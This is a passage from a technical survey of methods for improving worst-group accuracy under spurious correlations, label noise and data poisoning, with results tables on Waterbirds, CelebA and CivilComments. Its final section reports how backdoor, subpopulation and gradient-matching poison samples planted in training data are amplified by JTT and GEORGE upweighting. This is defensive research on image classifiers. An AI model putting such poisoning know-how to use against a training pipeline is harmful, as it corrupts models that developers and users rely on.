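where $h(x)_y$ is the model's score for class $y$, $\hat p(y \mid b)$ is the estimated frequency of label $y$ when the biased classifier predicts $b$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The second term already accounts for whatever the shortcut predicts, so $h$ has to learn the rest. At test time the model uses $h$ alone.

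ULA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without any group labels, though the CelebA results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 3.7 points). For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of a self-supervised one. They also tested the selection criterion separately, on small photographs with artificial corruptions as the spurious attribute. Its correlation with accuracy on a group-balanced test set was 0.82, compared with 0.69 when the guesses came from an ordinary supervised network. A supervised network can fit its training set completely, in which case its guesses mostly match the true labels and the criterion becomes ordinary accuracy.

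### Counting flipped labels

XRM (cross-risk minimization) avoids that problem by never judging an example only by a network that trained on it. It splits the training data into random halves and trains one network on each. At every step, each network also makes predictions for the half it has not seen. If a prediction disagrees with an example's label, XRM may replace the label with the prediction, with probability

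$$\frac{p - 1/C}{1 - 1/C},$$

where $p$ is the network's confidence in its prediction and $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence flips the label 80% of the time. The other network then trains on the flipped label. The procedure deliberately makes both networks more biased, so that in the end they get the majority right and the minority wrong.

XRM chooses the network settings that leave the most labels different from the originals at the end of training. It then marks every training and validation example that at least one network misclassifies. The marked and unmarked examples within each label form separate groups, which are used to train and tune group DRO.

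*Discovering Environments with XRM* reports an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% with inferred groups and 80.5% with the true ones across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The next table compares the approaches on two of these datasets. Its figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Criterion for choosing settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
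| JTT | Average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| JTT | Worst class | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| MARLA | Worst class | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| ULA | Worst guessed group | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| XRM with group DRO | Flipped labels, then guessed groups | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| JTT | True validation groups | 86.7% | 81.1% |

On these benchmarks, methods with no group labels now match or beat JTT with validation group labels. But researchers developed these methods on datasets whose groups they already knew. For instance, the evidence for XRM's counting rule is that the number of flips closely tracked worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and measuring that accuracy requires group labels. The rule also relies on confident mistakes coming from a shortcut, but some may come from errors in the class labels.

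Every method of this kind has a more basic limit. *Discovering Environments with XRM* demonstrates it with coloured digits, where shape and colour both predict the label in training but only one does in the test.

| Agreement with the label in training | Feature that still works in the test | ERM | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
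| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

The first two rows have indistinguishable training data, and so do the last two, so no procedure that uses only the training examples and their labels can determine whether to use XRM or ERM. XRM assumes that the feature a network learns first is spurious. This is true of backgrounds in Waterbirds, but the training data alone can't establish it. Group labels are one way to supply the missing information.

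### When validation labels also train the model

ProME (August 2026) makes heavier use of validation labels than JTT does. It first trains a network by ERM for a few epochs, then measures how much closer each training image's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It splits the data at the median of this margin and continues training with a penalty on differences between the two halves. The split is coarse on Waterbirds, where even a margin that placed all 240 minority images in the lower half would make them only 10% of that half.

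During this stage, ProME saves several copies of the network. It fits a new last layer for each copy on the validation set, weighting the true groups equally, then keeps the copy with the highest worst-group accuracy on that set. Selection therefore requires true group labels. It could also favour copies that overfit, because each is scored on the same images used to train its last layer.

ProME refits the last layer of each saved copy of the model before ranking the copies, because DFR showed that a poor last layer can hide good features. On Waterbirds, four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before refitting and 1.25 points after. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues got 86.9% from a single saved copy and 89.3% by choosing among several.

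These results also suggest that most of the improvement comes from refitting on labelled images. The Waterbirds result after refitting was 90.7% without the penalty and 90.3% with it. Where the labelled images come from matters more than the penalty. When Wang and colleagues fitted the last layer on group-balanced training images instead of validation images, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.5% to 73.8% on Waterbirds, but only from 89.4% to 87.6% on CelebA. The network has probably memorized most of the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, while CelebA's smallest group is about 25 times as large.

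ProME averages 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The next best method that also fits on validation groups averages 83.9%, and XRM averages 83.1% without group labels. About three quarters of ProME's lead over the next best method comes from CivilComments.

### Labels for the wrong groups

Validation labels help only if they describe the right attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* uses as its motivating example a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not close the gap. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

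The paper recreates this situation in four datasets. In the X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious attribute is a pacemaker. The presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. A model that relies on pacemakers is therefore less accurate for the second sex, and a developer who compares results by sex will probably try to balance the sexes.

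Weighting the sexes differently cannot remove the correlation between pacemaker and diagnosis. The mixture of images within each sex stays the same, so the overall agreement between pacemaker and diagnosis stays between 80% and 95%. Weighting the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis can bring the agreement to the 50% required to remove the correlation.

The results match this arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on the worse-off group of the second attribute (sex, in the X-ray case), averaged over the four datasets and over group DRO and resampling.

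| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-off group |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% |

Including pacemakers in the groups therefore helped the worse-off sex most. Using the second attribute alone reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, although the average drop in the table is smaller than the variation between runs. Errors in the group labels did less damage than choosing the wrong attribute. Accuracy was still 74.1% when half of the labels for the correct groups were corrupted.

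For JTT, which uses groups only to choose settings, the pattern is less clear. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On X-rays, ERM had an AUC of 0.740. JTT had an AUC of 0.791 when tuned on groups defined by sex alone or by pacemaker and diagnosis, but 0.682 when tuned on groups defined by all three variables. Many groupings produced identical scores, presumably because they led to the same model being chosen from a short list. With so few candidates, tuning on the wrong groups can lead to a good model by luck.

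### Groups missing from the labels or the data

A developer may also label some relevant groups and miss others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of two or more groups contains at least one group for which, when group DRO omits it, either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups or some optimal solution for them has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

With two groups, a model that has a lower loss than ERM on the remaining group must have a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. Otherwise its average loss would be lower than ERM's, which is impossible because ERM has the lowest average loss by definition. The theorem doesn't imply that every omission does harm, and it doesn't quantify the harm.

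Gourabathina and colleagues labelled only one identity at a time in the CivilComments validation set, then tested on all identities. With only mentions of Black people labelled, worst-group accuracy was 48.0% for ERM, 57.8% for JTT, 38.1% for AFR and 66.1% for MARLA. Labelling a different identity instead barely changed JTT's result. With all identities labelled, JTT reaches 69.3%, AFR 68.7% and MARLA 72.9%, but the JTT and AFR figures come from the original papers, so differences in implementation may explain part of the drop. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine such tests across four datasets. It still needs examples of the neglected group in the data it learns its correction from.

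Sometimes a group has no training examples, so there is nothing to upweight. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, where the task was to name the object's shape. Each shape appeared in only some of the six colours during training, but in all six at test time.

| Colours per shape in training | Share of test combinations seen in training | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | ULA |
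|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

The accuracy of ERM, JTT and group DRO stayed close to the share of combinations in the training data, as if they classified those correctly and nearly all the others incorrectly. Group labels could not help, because the validation set lacked the same combinations as the training set. ULA did much better, but Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute this to self-supervised pretraining. ULA predicted the spurious attribute, colour, poorly on this task, and using the true colours instead gave a much higher accuracy.

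## What happens when some training labels are wrong?

Methods that select training examples by their errors or losses depend on correct labels, but people who label large datasets make mistakes. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that up to 40% of the labels in some human-annotated image datasets are wrong. A much lower error rate is enough to make JTT fail.

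### Why a wrong label looks like a minority example

If someone mislabels a landbird on land as "waterbird", a network that relies on the background predicts "landbird", so the image counts as an error and has a high loss. A real waterbird on land also has a high loss, because it has the same label and the same kind of background. A rule based only on the loss therefore can't tell the two images apart.

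Wrong labels can easily outnumber the examples in a minority group. Suppose a random 10% of the labels in every group of Waterbirds are wrong, a pattern called symmetric noise. About 480 of the 4,795 training labels are then wrong, but only 56 training images show waterbirds on land. The table gives the expected counts, sorted by recorded label.

| Recorded label and background | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
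|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,148 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 951 | 18 | 2% |
| Landbird on water | 166 | 106 | 39% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 350 | 87% |

A model that used only the background would misclassify the 672 images in the last two rows, and 456 of them have wrong labels. The 24 minority images with wrong labels no longer look like exceptions, because those labels match their backgrounds.

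If the network has partly learned to recognize the bird, mislabelled majority images should have even higher losses than real minority images. When a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, both the bird and the background conflict with the label, whereas only the background conflicts with the label of a real waterbird on land. Rules that favour the very highest losses are therefore the most vulnerable to label errors.

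Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong and a rule selects the fraction $\theta$ of examples with the highest losses, the share of wrong labels among the selected examples is at least

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\eta}{\theta}\right),$$

minus a term that vanishes as the number of input features grows. When 10% of the labels are wrong, the top 20% of losses are at least half wrong labels, and the top 5% are almost entirely wrong labels.

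### How far accuracy falls

Oh and colleagues flipped random labels in Waterbirds and CelebA to measure how much wrong labels reduce worst-group accuracy. The table gives their results at four noise levels. END is their own method.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
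| LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds, JTT does worse than ERM at every noise level above zero. On CelebA, JTT is still far ahead of ERM at 10% noise, but its performance then drops sharply, and its results at 20% have a standard deviation of 36 points across runs. LfF's performance changes little with noise on Waterbirds, where it beat ERM by only two points without noise, but it fails on CelebA.

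JTT's *average* accuracy on Waterbirds was only 13.5% at 20% noise and 10.7% at 30%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the final model had mostly learned to predict the wrong class. A large upweight factor can cause this, and Oh and colleagues list a factor of 50 for the error set. At 20% noise, about 700 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird". If the identification model misclassified all of them, the final training set would contain 35,000 copies of landbirds on land with the wrong label and about 2,800 with the right one. The same calculation predicts a reversal at 10% noise too, but average accuracy there was 67.0%, perhaps because the identification model had already memorized many of the wrong labels.

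The settings therefore cause part of the collapse. A developer with a correctly labelled validation set could notice the failure and lower the upweight factor towards 1, where JTT becomes ordinary ERM, though this would lose most of JTT's benefit.

### Selecting by uncertainty instead of loss

Oh and colleagues' remedy is to select examples on which the identification model is unsure, whatever their labels. They measure uncertainty by *predictive entropy*. With two classes and a predicted probability $p$ for one of them, this is

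$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$. If a model gives a landbird on land a 98% probability of being a landbird, the entropy is 0.10 whether or not the label is right. With the wrong label, the loss is 3.9. An image with conflicting bird and background might get probabilities of 60% and 40%, for an entropy of 0.67.

This works only if the model is actually unsure about the minority. A network that relies entirely on the background is confidently wrong about waterbirds on land, and a network that has memorized the wrong labels may be unsure about those examples instead. END (entropy-based debiasing) therefore changes how the identification model trains in three ways:

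- Its loss is $2 - 2p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the recorded label. This is twice the generalized cross-entropy of LfF with $q = 1$, so examples that strongly contradict the model have little influence.
- A penalty on confident predictions keeps the model from becoming too sure about the minority.
- Random noise in each parameter update produces a series of slightly different networks, whose predictions END averages.

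END then fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve) to the entropies, selects the examples in its upper tail, and trains a final model on the data with extra copies of those examples added.

On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, entropy selection without the special loss or the confidence penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 2.7% for JTT. Adding both raised it to 81.8%. Adding only the loss lowered it to 57.0%, and adding only the penalty lowered it to 45.9%, both below ERM.

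The selection is also imprecise. At 30% noise, at most 30% of the selected Waterbirds images came from the minority groups. This imprecision may be why END does slightly worse than JTT on clean Waterbirds data.

Oh and colleagues support their choice of entropy with a theorem about a simplified problem. Each input has $d$ features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and the features are independent within each class. Every feature is somewhat more common in one class than in the other, and none is nearly certain in either. The classes are equally common, and every label has the same probability $\eta < 1/2$ of being wrong. The model is linear and fits the noisy labels with squared loss and unlimited data. When $d$ is large, nearly all the most uncertain examples have unusually few of the features typical of their true class.

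Label noise does not change this result because it multiplies every coefficient of the linear model by $1 - 2\eta$. This makes the predictions less confident, but the ranking of the examples by entropy stays the same.

The theorem supports the method less than it seems to. It treats all predictive features alike, whether spurious or not, so it shows only that uncertain examples are atypical of their class, not that they belong to a minority group. It also assumes that features are independent, but in Waterbirds the background affects many features at once. Finally, under the theorem's assumptions the model predicts almost every true label correctly, so no group defined by a single feature would have low accuracy.

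Oh and colleagues also ran a test on data with naturally occurring noise. The data were measured binding strengths between drugs and proteins, which vary with laboratory conditions. The worst group's mean squared error was 0.86 with ERM, 0.79 with END, and 1.20 when they gave extra weight to the 500 examples with the highest losses. The gap between END and ERM is smaller than ERM's variation between runs.

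### Discarding or correcting the suspicious labels

An alternative is to clean the data before reweighting. DORO, a method from Zhai, Dan and colleagues, ignores the examples with the highest losses, a fixed fraction of each batch, and applies CVaR DRO to the rest. It helps when the outliers have clearly higher losses than the neglected group.

Suppose 10% of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong, and a model that uses only the background has about the same loss on all 672 of its errors. Removing the 480 examples with the highest losses would then remove about 154 of the 216 correctly labelled minority images. If the model had partly learned to recognise the birds, this step would remove fewer of these images, because the mislabelled examples would tend to have the highest losses.

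Correcting the labels avoids discarding images. KNN-RAD does this for a last-layer method, RAD (regularized annotation of domains). *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAD for datasets with missing or unreliable attribute labels. RAD fits a linear classifier to a trained network's features with a strong $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets most coefficients to zero and is meant to leave only the spurious features. RAD then refits the last layer with extra weight on the examples that this classifier gets wrong.

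Wrong attribute labels, the problem that originally motivated RAD, do less damage than wrong class labels. Suppose each of two minority groups makes up 2.5% of the data, and 10% of the attribute labels are wrong. A developer discards examples until the four recorded groups are equal in size, intending each minority group to make up 25% of what remains. By the RAD paper's formula, each one's true share is only about 8%. In the paper's linear model, worst-group accuracy falls to that of ERM as the noise approaches 50%, but not below it. Wrong class labels can push a method's worst-group accuracy far below that of ERM.

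RAD is also vulnerable to wrong class labels, because it selects examples that a model misclassifies. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) adds a label-correction step before RAD. For each example, the combined method, KNN-RAD, finds the $k$ examples with the most similar features and replaces the example's label with the majority label among them.

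If an example's neighbours all belong to its own class and each has an independent 30% chance of a wrong label, the vote fails only when more than half of their labels are wrong. This happens 16% of the time with 5 neighbours and less than 3% of the time with 21. More neighbours help as long as the classes form tight, separate clusters. The features of coloured digits form several clusters per class, some close to the other class, so Stromberg and colleagues had to use fewer neighbours for this data.

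A noise-resistant loss for the identification model can't replace this step. A model that resists wrong labels predicts the true class, so its predictions differ from the wrong labels and every mislabeled example goes into the error set. When Stromberg and colleagues tried such a loss in RAD, worst-group accuracy on CelebA still fell from 80.7% at 10% label noise to 46.5% at 20%.

Their main results on Waterbirds show how much the vote helps. The bottom row gives results for a last layer refitted on equal-sized groups, with true attribute labels but noisy class labels.

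| Method | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| KNN-RAD | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Equal-sized groups | 92.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 78.1% |

SELF does worst. The version in this test keeps the misclassified examples with the highest losses, which are the most likely to have wrong labels. At 30% noise, KNN-RAD even does better than balancing with true attribute labels, which leaves the wrong class labels in place.

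However, these results are for an easy case. Stromberg and colleagues took the features from a network trained on clean labels and added label noise only to the held-out images used for refitting. They expected features to be fairly robust to noise. When Jo and colleagues added label noise to the training set, so that it affected the whole process, KNN-RAD's accuracy at 30% noise was 68.9% instead of 86.9%.

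### Weighting examples by a trusted set

A developer who has a small set of examples with correct class and group labels can weight each training example by how well it fits that set, so that the example's own loss matters less.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) does this with a method called GSR. It trains a network by ERM on 90% of the training data and refits the last layer on the other 10%, with a separate weight for each example. Half of the validation set serves as the trusted set, and the other half is used to choose the model. For each example $i$ and group $g$, GSR computes the influence

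$$I_{i,g} = -\nabla L_g(\psi)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\psi).$$

Here $\psi$ is the last layer's parameters, $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ in the trusted set, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The influence estimates how fast the loss on group $g$ would rise if example $i$ had more weight. GSR lowers the weights of examples with positive influence and raises those of examples with negative influence, prioritizing the groups with the highest losses. It then refits the last layer and repeats the process, 100 times on Waterbirds.

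A mislabeled example moves the last layer in the wrong direction and raises the loss on the trusted set, so the example's weight should fall. In the paper's test, almost all minority images with wrong labels ended up with weights near zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly even with 40% of the labels flipped. But the wrong labels were only in the 10% of the training data used for refitting. The features were still learned from clean labels, which was also a weakness of the KNN-RAD test.

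POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues (October 2026), uses optimal transport to turn the distribution of the training set into that of a *reference set* of validation images with correct class and group labels. Optimal transport matches the two distributions so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. POTER uses the squared distance between image features, and only matches images with the same recorded label.

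Solving this problem gives each training example a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if the example had more weight. The example's weight in training is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more uneven. POTER then rescales the weights so that each class has the same total, limits the largest ones and trains a single network.

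Suppose the reference set for the label "waterbird" consists of waterbirds on land. A landbird mislabeled as a waterbird looks different from these images, so it matches them poorly and gets a low weight. An ordinary waterbird on open water also gets a low weight, while a real waterbird on land gets a high one. When Jo and colleagues replaced optimal transport with the average distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds data fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Optimal transport divides a limited amount of reference weight among the training images, so a crowded region can't get high weights merely by being close to a few reference images.

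The next table gives Jo and colleagues' results for worst-group accuracy with random label noise in the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
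| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Group labels don't protect group DRO from wrong class labels. If the recorded class label helps define the groups, most images recorded as "waterbirds on land" really show landbirds. The group's loss stays high, so group DRO keeps giving it more weight.

POTER has a large lead over KNN-RAD at 30% noise, but END is much closer. END scored 81.8% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA at that noise level in Oh and colleagues' experiments, so POTER's lead on CelebA is only 0.4 points. Jo and colleagues took END's figures from the original paper because END's code is not public. POTER's advantage over END is clearer at low noise levels.

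On CivilComments with 30% label noise, AFR (63.3%), POTER (63.1%) and KNN-RAD (62.9%) scored almost the same, while group DRO fell to 50.1%. Jo and colleagues think that tuning led AFR to weight examples almost equally within each class, so only its class balancing still had an effect.

POTER's features come from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so wrong training labels can't damage them, while KNN-RAD's come from a network trained on the noisy labels. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two methods' results, and running KNN-RAD's vote on ImageNet features would show how much.

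The other resource is the reference set. For the tests with random noise, it had equal numbers of images with matching and mismatched backgrounds in each class. On Waterbirds, a set balanced this way could include nearly all 1,199 validation images. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels, accuracy on Waterbirds fell but was still 82.5%, although about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were then landbirds. The training labels were clean in that test, so it doesn't show what happens when both sets contain errors, as they probably would if the same people had labelled them.

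### When the errors are concentrated in the minority groups

Random noise affects every group at the same rate. In practice, people may mislabel unusual images more often than typical ones, and an attacker could plant such errors. Jo and colleagues therefore flipped labels only in minority groups, using both such groups in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA.

| Share of minority labels flipped | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
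|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

At the highest rate, only about 144 Waterbirds labels are wrong, or 3% of the training set. Yet KNN-RAD scores 7.5%, compared with 68.9% when ten times as many wrong labels are spread across all groups.

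Voting fails here because it relies on most of an example's neighbours having correct labels. At 60% noise, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird". If a waterbird on land has only others of its kind as neighbours, a vote among 5 of them is right 32% of the time, and adding neighbours lowers that figure, to 17% with 21.

This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on Waterbirds had already fallen to 52.9% at 40% noise, where most labels in each group are still correct. Some neighbours probably come from other groups. Training on these labels makes a network rely even more on the background, since a waterbird on land labelled "landbird" fits the shortcut. The network's features may then place waterbirds on land among the 3,498 landbirds on land, which would outvote even the correct labels. The vote would change those labels to "landbird", so the examples would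 no longer contradict the shortcut by the time RAD came to select them.

POTER compares each image with correctly labelled examples instead of using the vote. Its reference set for this test consisted only of minority images, and on Waterbirds it included 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the whole training set. A developer with these images could also use them to refit the last layer, as DFR does. Jo and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so it is unclear how much of POTER's robustness comes from optimal transport and how much from the clean images.

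They also did not test JTT with concentrated errors, which it might handle better than random noise. When a minority image is mislabeled, its label matches its background, so a model that relies on the background predicts that label and the image stays out of the error set. At 60% noise on Waterbirds, about 96 minority images would still have correct labels, and these are the ones the model would misclassify.

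## What happens when an attacker has planted samples?

A *poison sample* is a training example that an attacker has planted to change what the model learns. Attackers can do this because developers often train on data from third parties. An attacker can usually plant only a few samples, and these tend to have little influence on ordinary training. JTT could increase their influence, because if the identification model misclassifies them, the final model trains on up to 100 copies of each.

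In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by planting samples in Waterbirds and CelebA, then running JTT and the clustering method GEORGE on the poisoned data. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network pretrained on ImageNet, kept JTT's original number of epochs and upweight factor, and ran each experiment three times.

### Three kinds of attack

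| Attack | What the attacker plants | Intended effect | Attack success rate | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Images with a wrong label and a small visual marker | The model misclassifies any image with the marker | Share of test images that the model gets right without the marker and wrong with it | 1% |
| Subpopulation attack | Images from one group with a wrong label | Low accuracy on that group | Relative drop in the group's accuracy, compared with a model trained on clean data | 2% |
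| Gradient matching | Slightly altered images with correct labels | Wrong answers on a few chosen test images | Share of the chosen images that the model misclassifies | 1% |

The success rate means something different for each attack, so a rate of 20% for one isn't comparable to 20% for another.

In the main backdoor tests, the poison samples in Waterbirds were landbirds on land, labeled "waterbird", and those in CelebA were non-blond men, labeled "blond". Each therefore had the same recorded label and attribute as the smallest group. Waterbirds contained about 47 poison samples and 56 real waterbirds on land, while CelebA contained about 1,600 poison samples and 1,387 blond men. A model that relies on the background or on gender will get both the poison samples and the real members of the smallest group wrong, just as it does with accidental label errors.

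### Which examples the first stage selects

The table shows what percentage of each kind of example ended up in JTT's error set or in GEORGE's smallest cluster.

| Method and dataset | Attack | Poison | Smallest group | Landbirds on water | Majority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 38.7% | 4.8% |
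| JTT, Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 100% | 96.2% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | – | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | – | 12.5% |

Both methods selected nearly all the poisoned samples, a slightly larger share than they selected of the smallest group. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues had GEORGE set the number of clusters automatically, it still produced a small cluster made up mostly of poisoned samples and waterbirds on land. This is probably because the land background sets both kinds of image apart from other images labelled "waterbird".

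For gradient matching, JTT's selection was arguably correct. That attack altered real images of waterbirds on land without changing their labels, so the poison samples still belonged to the minority group. The published figures also suggest that only nine of the group's 56 images were left unaltered, since poisoning 1% of the training set means altering 47 images. If JTT found all nine in two runs and eight in the third, the average share found would be 96.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, almost exactly the reported result.

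Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested JTT on three versions of Spawrious, another image benchmark for spurious correlations. JTT's error set included at least 97.4% of the poisoned samples but no more than 10% of any of the eight legitimate groups, so JTT gave the attacker's samples extra weight without finding a neglected group.

### Attack success with and without upweighting

To isolate the effect of upweighting, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three cases. In the first, they ran each method unchanged. In the second, they removed all poison from the selected examples, so it stayed in the training set but got no extra weight. In the third, they expanded the selected examples to include any poison the method had missed. The table shows the attack success rates.

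| Method and dataset | Attack | Method as it is | No poison upweighted | All poison upweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% | 20.9% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 31.4% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 20.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 15.8% | 0.4% | 16.5% |

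Without extra weight, the backdoor and subpopulation attacks almost always failed. With the methods as they are, these attacks did about as well as when all the poison was upweighted. (The subpopulation attack even did better, but the two figures have standard deviations of 6.0 and 3.3 points.)

On CelebA, the backdoor barely showed in the usual accuracy measures. Standard JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 79.3% and an average accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 79.2% and 83.6% when the poisoned samples got no extra weight. A developer who tuned JTT on clean validation images, even with group labels, would have seen nothing wrong. The subpopulation attack on Waterbirds was much easier to notice because it lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.3% to 61.6% and average accuracy from 90.8% to 66.0%.

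The selection rates imply that the error set in the Waterbirds backdoor test contained about 390 images, about 46 of them poison. Counting each image in the set 100 times raised poison from 1% of the training data to about 11%. The same calculation for CelebA gives about 8%, yet the attack succeeded nearly five times as often there, so the share of poison can't explain the difference in success. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that CelebA is easier to poison because it is larger and more varied. The number of different poison images may also matter, since CelebA's training data included about 1,600 and Waterbirds' only 47.

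### Settings, network size and the choice of images

The 20.4% success rate on Waterbirds depends on the amount of poison and the extra weight it gets. The rate fell to 3.5% when 0.4% of the training set (about 19 images) was poisoned, and rose to 59.8% at 2%. The standard deviation at 2% was 46 points, so the backdoor must have worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. GEORGE's rate at 2% was 52.5%. When the poison got no extra weight, no rate in these tests exceeded 0.7%.

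A smaller upweight factor made the backdoor more effective. The attack's success rate was 66.6% with a factor of 20, 28.8% with 50 and 20.4% with 100. It was 29.4% with 150, but that result varied too much between runs to be informative. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call the result surprising and offer no explanation. One possible explanation is that they kept the version of the final model with the best validation worst-group accuracy, which may come later in training when the factor is smaller, giving the network more time to learn the marker. Success should fall again as the factor approaches 1, where JTT becomes ERM, but they tested no factor below 20.

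Training the identification model for 80, 100 or 200 epochs instead of 60 left the attack's success rate between 17.7% and 29.5%. Stopping at 40 epochs raised that rate to 45.7% and lowered worst-group accuracy to 65.3%, probably because the error set then included many ordinary images.

A larger network was more vulnerable. With a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the backdoor succeeded 70.6% of the time when the poison got extra weight and 0.9% when it did not. Similarly, *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable to subpopulation attacks across 1,626 experiments on image and text data.

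Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also varied which CelebA group the backdoor images came from, which helps check the explanation. In each case, these images carried the opposite of their true label.

| Group the poison came from | Average loss without poison | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 0.07 | 97.7% |
| Non-blond women | 0.16 | 97.4% |
| Blond women | 0.79 | 91.2% |
| Blond men | 1.90 | 0.1% |

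JTT's identification model classifies nearly all blond men as "not blond". If an attacker gives them that label, the prediction matches it, so the images stay out of the error set and get no extra weight. The model classifies about half of blond women correctly, so about half of those mislabelled "not blond" should enter the error set. That was apparently enough for the attack to reach a 91.2% success rate.

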